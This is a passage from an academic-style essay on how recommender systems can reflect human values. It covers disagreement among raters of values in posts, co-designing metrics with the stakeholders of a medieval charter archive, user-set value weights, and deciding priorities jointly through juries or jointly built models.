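| The same model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The low correlation of 0.201 between two people exaggerates their disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most of the ratings are zeros. Suppose one person sees only caring in a post and another sees only dependability. They agree about 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is −1/18, slightly lower than if their answers were unrelated. If both rate every value zero, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave such cases out. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare one row with another.

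They also report a measure that is easier to interpret. On average, a person's rating differed from the consensus of the other raters by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. The gap was about 1.6 points for caring and humility, and only 0.4 for personal security. Even in posts the team had selected because they seemed to express personal security, its average rating was 0.6. The small gap therefore mostly reflects agreement that the value was absent, and doesn't show that people understand it the same way.

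A language model also had trouble identifying humility. When people rated posts for humility, the ones the model had picked out as expressing it averaged 1.43 and the others averaged 1.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The raters' comments show how they came to disagree. One post reported that a large solar storm was about to reach the Earth. One rater praised the author for telling others about an important event, which is a kind of care. Another thought of the northern lights and the planet's beauty, and saw humility and an appreciation of nature. In a post about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one rater saw gratitude to those who had supported him, and another saw a story about his success. None of these readings is a mistake, and the raters could have had identical definitions of caring and still have noticed different parts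 of the post.

People's own values seem to have affected which values they noticed in posts. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, dominance and societal security, how strongly someone held the value helped predict whether they would see it.

Most of the improvement in the final row of the table came from training the model on consensus ratings, not from personalization. One person's ratings correlated with another's at 0.201. The consensus model's predictions correlated with a person's ratings at 0.294, and adjusting the model to that person added another 0.040. For this adjustment, each person rated 25 further examples, chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them most. An average usually predicts someone's ratings better than a stranger's ratings do, because it smooths out both careless answers and real differences of opinion. Asking the same people to rate the same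 posts again a month later would help to separate carelessness from real disagreement.

The study covers only Americans and one platform, and it looks at what people see in posts, not what they want from a feed. Still, it shows that good definitions are not enough, because people who had learned the definitions and passed a test differed a good deal in how they applied them. A system that gives each post one score for caring, as the Schwartz-based feed does, will seem accurate to some users and odd to others, even if they all asked for more caring posts.

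### Asking the people affected

One response is to work out the values for each service with the people it affects, instead of using a general list. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, did this for Monasterium.net, a digital archive of more than 685,000 documents, mostly medieval charters. They chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates and held an hour-long discussion with each of five groups: archivists and librarians, organisations that supply material, the people who run the site, researchers and teachers who use it, and publishers and others who use the results.

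The groups raised points that a list for social media would probably not contain. Most disliked the idea of recommending popular documents. A participant asked why anyone would care whether a charter was trending, and another said that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be interesting for that reason. Participants also worried about which documents were in the archive. One said that recommendations based on the existing data would perpetuate the interests of scholars from the 19th and early 20th centuries.

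Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues used the discussions to propose eight directions for metrics, arranged by stage of research. For the discovery stage, they suggest measuring how evenly recommendations cover different archives, periods and kinds of document. For the last stage, they suggest checking whether recommended documents end up in publications or teaching materials, which could take years. The proposals fit the archive much better than "diversity" or "usefulness" would have without further explanation. But nobody has yet tested whether the metrics match what these people want.

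The researchers chose the three discussion topics (visibility, adapting to expertise, and transparency) from their own earlier work, and they sorted the answers partly into categories from the literature. Le Dantec and his co-authors might say that the study therefore still relied on a predefined list. This seems hard to avoid in a one-hour meeting, and the researchers also looked for patterns outside those categories.

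A bigger problem is that people without expertise were underrepresented, as Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge. One of the people who ran the site suggested that newcomers might benefit most from popular documents, because they don't yet know what the archive contains. Newcomers could have said whether this was true, but the groups consisted of experts, who mostly rejected popularity.

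Local work also leaves conflicts unsettled. The archive's groups disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or draw attention to the best documents. One of the eight proposals is a score for how well the system balances everyone's priorities, using weighted measures of satisfaction. As an invented example, suppose design A scores 8 with archivists and 5 with researchers, while design B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, A wins 6.5 to 6. If researchers count twice as much because there are more of them, B wins about 6.3 to 6. People can learn from the discussions why the two groups disagree, but not which weights are right.

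*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk*, an analysis of interviews with designers, also questions the assumption behind asking people about their values, which is that values are inner preferences people can report. It looks instead at what people are doing when they answer. An archivist who praises openness in front of four colleagues may be describing what guides her work, but she may also be presenting herself as a good archivist. Watching her choose between two sets of recommendations would give researchers some independent evidence.

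### Letting users set the weights

A service can instead keep a fixed list and let each user decide how much each value counts, as Alexandria's browser extension and the Schwartz-based feed do. This handles differences in priorities well, because one person can ask for more tradition and another for less without having to meet or persuade each other.

It deals less well with differences in meaning. A user who turns up humility gets more of what the software classifies as humility, and Epstein's results suggest that this may not be what the user meant. The personal adjustment would help a little, but it requires 25 questions. Users also can't give weight to something that isn't on the list.

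Most people also leave such settings alone, so they get the company's defaults. Stray and colleagues suggest collecting feedback during ordinary use, for example through votes or a "respect" button. More people would probably use a button than a page of sliders, but pressing it only records an opinion about one post, not how much safety the person would give up for free expression.

The most serious difficulty is that a user's choices affect other people. A man who gives tolerance no weight may get the feed he wants, full of posts that mock a local family, but the family has to live with neighbours who read them. Stray and colleagues say that users should clearly have substantial control over their recommendations, but it is less clear what to do when that control seems to harm somebody.

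Harm can also come from choices that would be harmless if only a few people made them. Suppose a town's newspaper needs 2,000 readers to stay in business and has 3,000, who all find its stories through the same feed. If half of them turn off civic news, the paper closes. The other 1,500 lose it too, although they had asked for civic news. Nobody did anything wrong, and no reader could have prevented the closure by changing their own settings.

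Epstein and colleagues add that people who choose posts by their values might end up in "value-based filter bubbles". They suggest promoting values that people share across party lines, but say that nobody has yet established which values those are or whether promoting them would work. They also warn that advertisers could target people using records of their values, so it matters who keeps those records.

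### Deciding priorities together

When one person's choice affects others, there is a case for deciding jointly. Stray and colleagues mention juries of users, and methods that let stakeholders help construct a metric. In a small-scale example from outside media, Min Kyung Lee and co-authors (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of how they would allocate donations, and each model's output then counted as a vote on where the food should go.

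Unlike user settings, a joint decision can give a say to people who don't use the service. The family in the example above could argue for a limit on mockery in everyone's feed. A public decision also gives a company a stronger justification than its own staff's opinions when users complain.

Doing this is much harder for a platform with a billion users than for a charity in one city. A randomly chosen jury will often leave out the people with most at stake. If a minority makes up 2% of users, a jury of 12 has about a 78% chance of including no one from that minority. The organisers could reserve seats, but they would have to decide which groups deserved one. A majority can also follow a fair procedure and still treat a minority badly, which is a reason to let some rights limit what a jury may decide.

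Twelve jurors might also vote to give "caring" more weight while picturing different posts. It would probably be better to show them several versions of real feeds and ask which one the platform should adopt, so that they judge what users will see rather than a word. Engineers would still have to turn the choice into a ranking score, and somebody would have to check later that the feed still resembled the one the jury picked.

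A platform could combine these approaches. Users could control things that mostly concern themselves, such as how much sport they see. The people affected by a service could help define what its values mean in that setting, and a broader group could set limits where other people could be harmed. This seems more promising than relying on any one approach. But someone would have to decide which choices belong to which group, and even the amount of sport in people's feeds matters to the clubs and reporters who depend on an audience.

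Value-sensitive design doesn't supply a procedure for this. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists "Framing and Prioritizing Values" and "Accounting for Power" among the field's unsolved problems. Stray and colleagues, who wrote the catalogue, write that there is "no widely-agreed process" for deciding which values to prioritize, how to measure them and how to settle the trade-offs between them. Their 2022 preprint lists this first among its open problems and describes juries and jointly built metrics as "not well developed".
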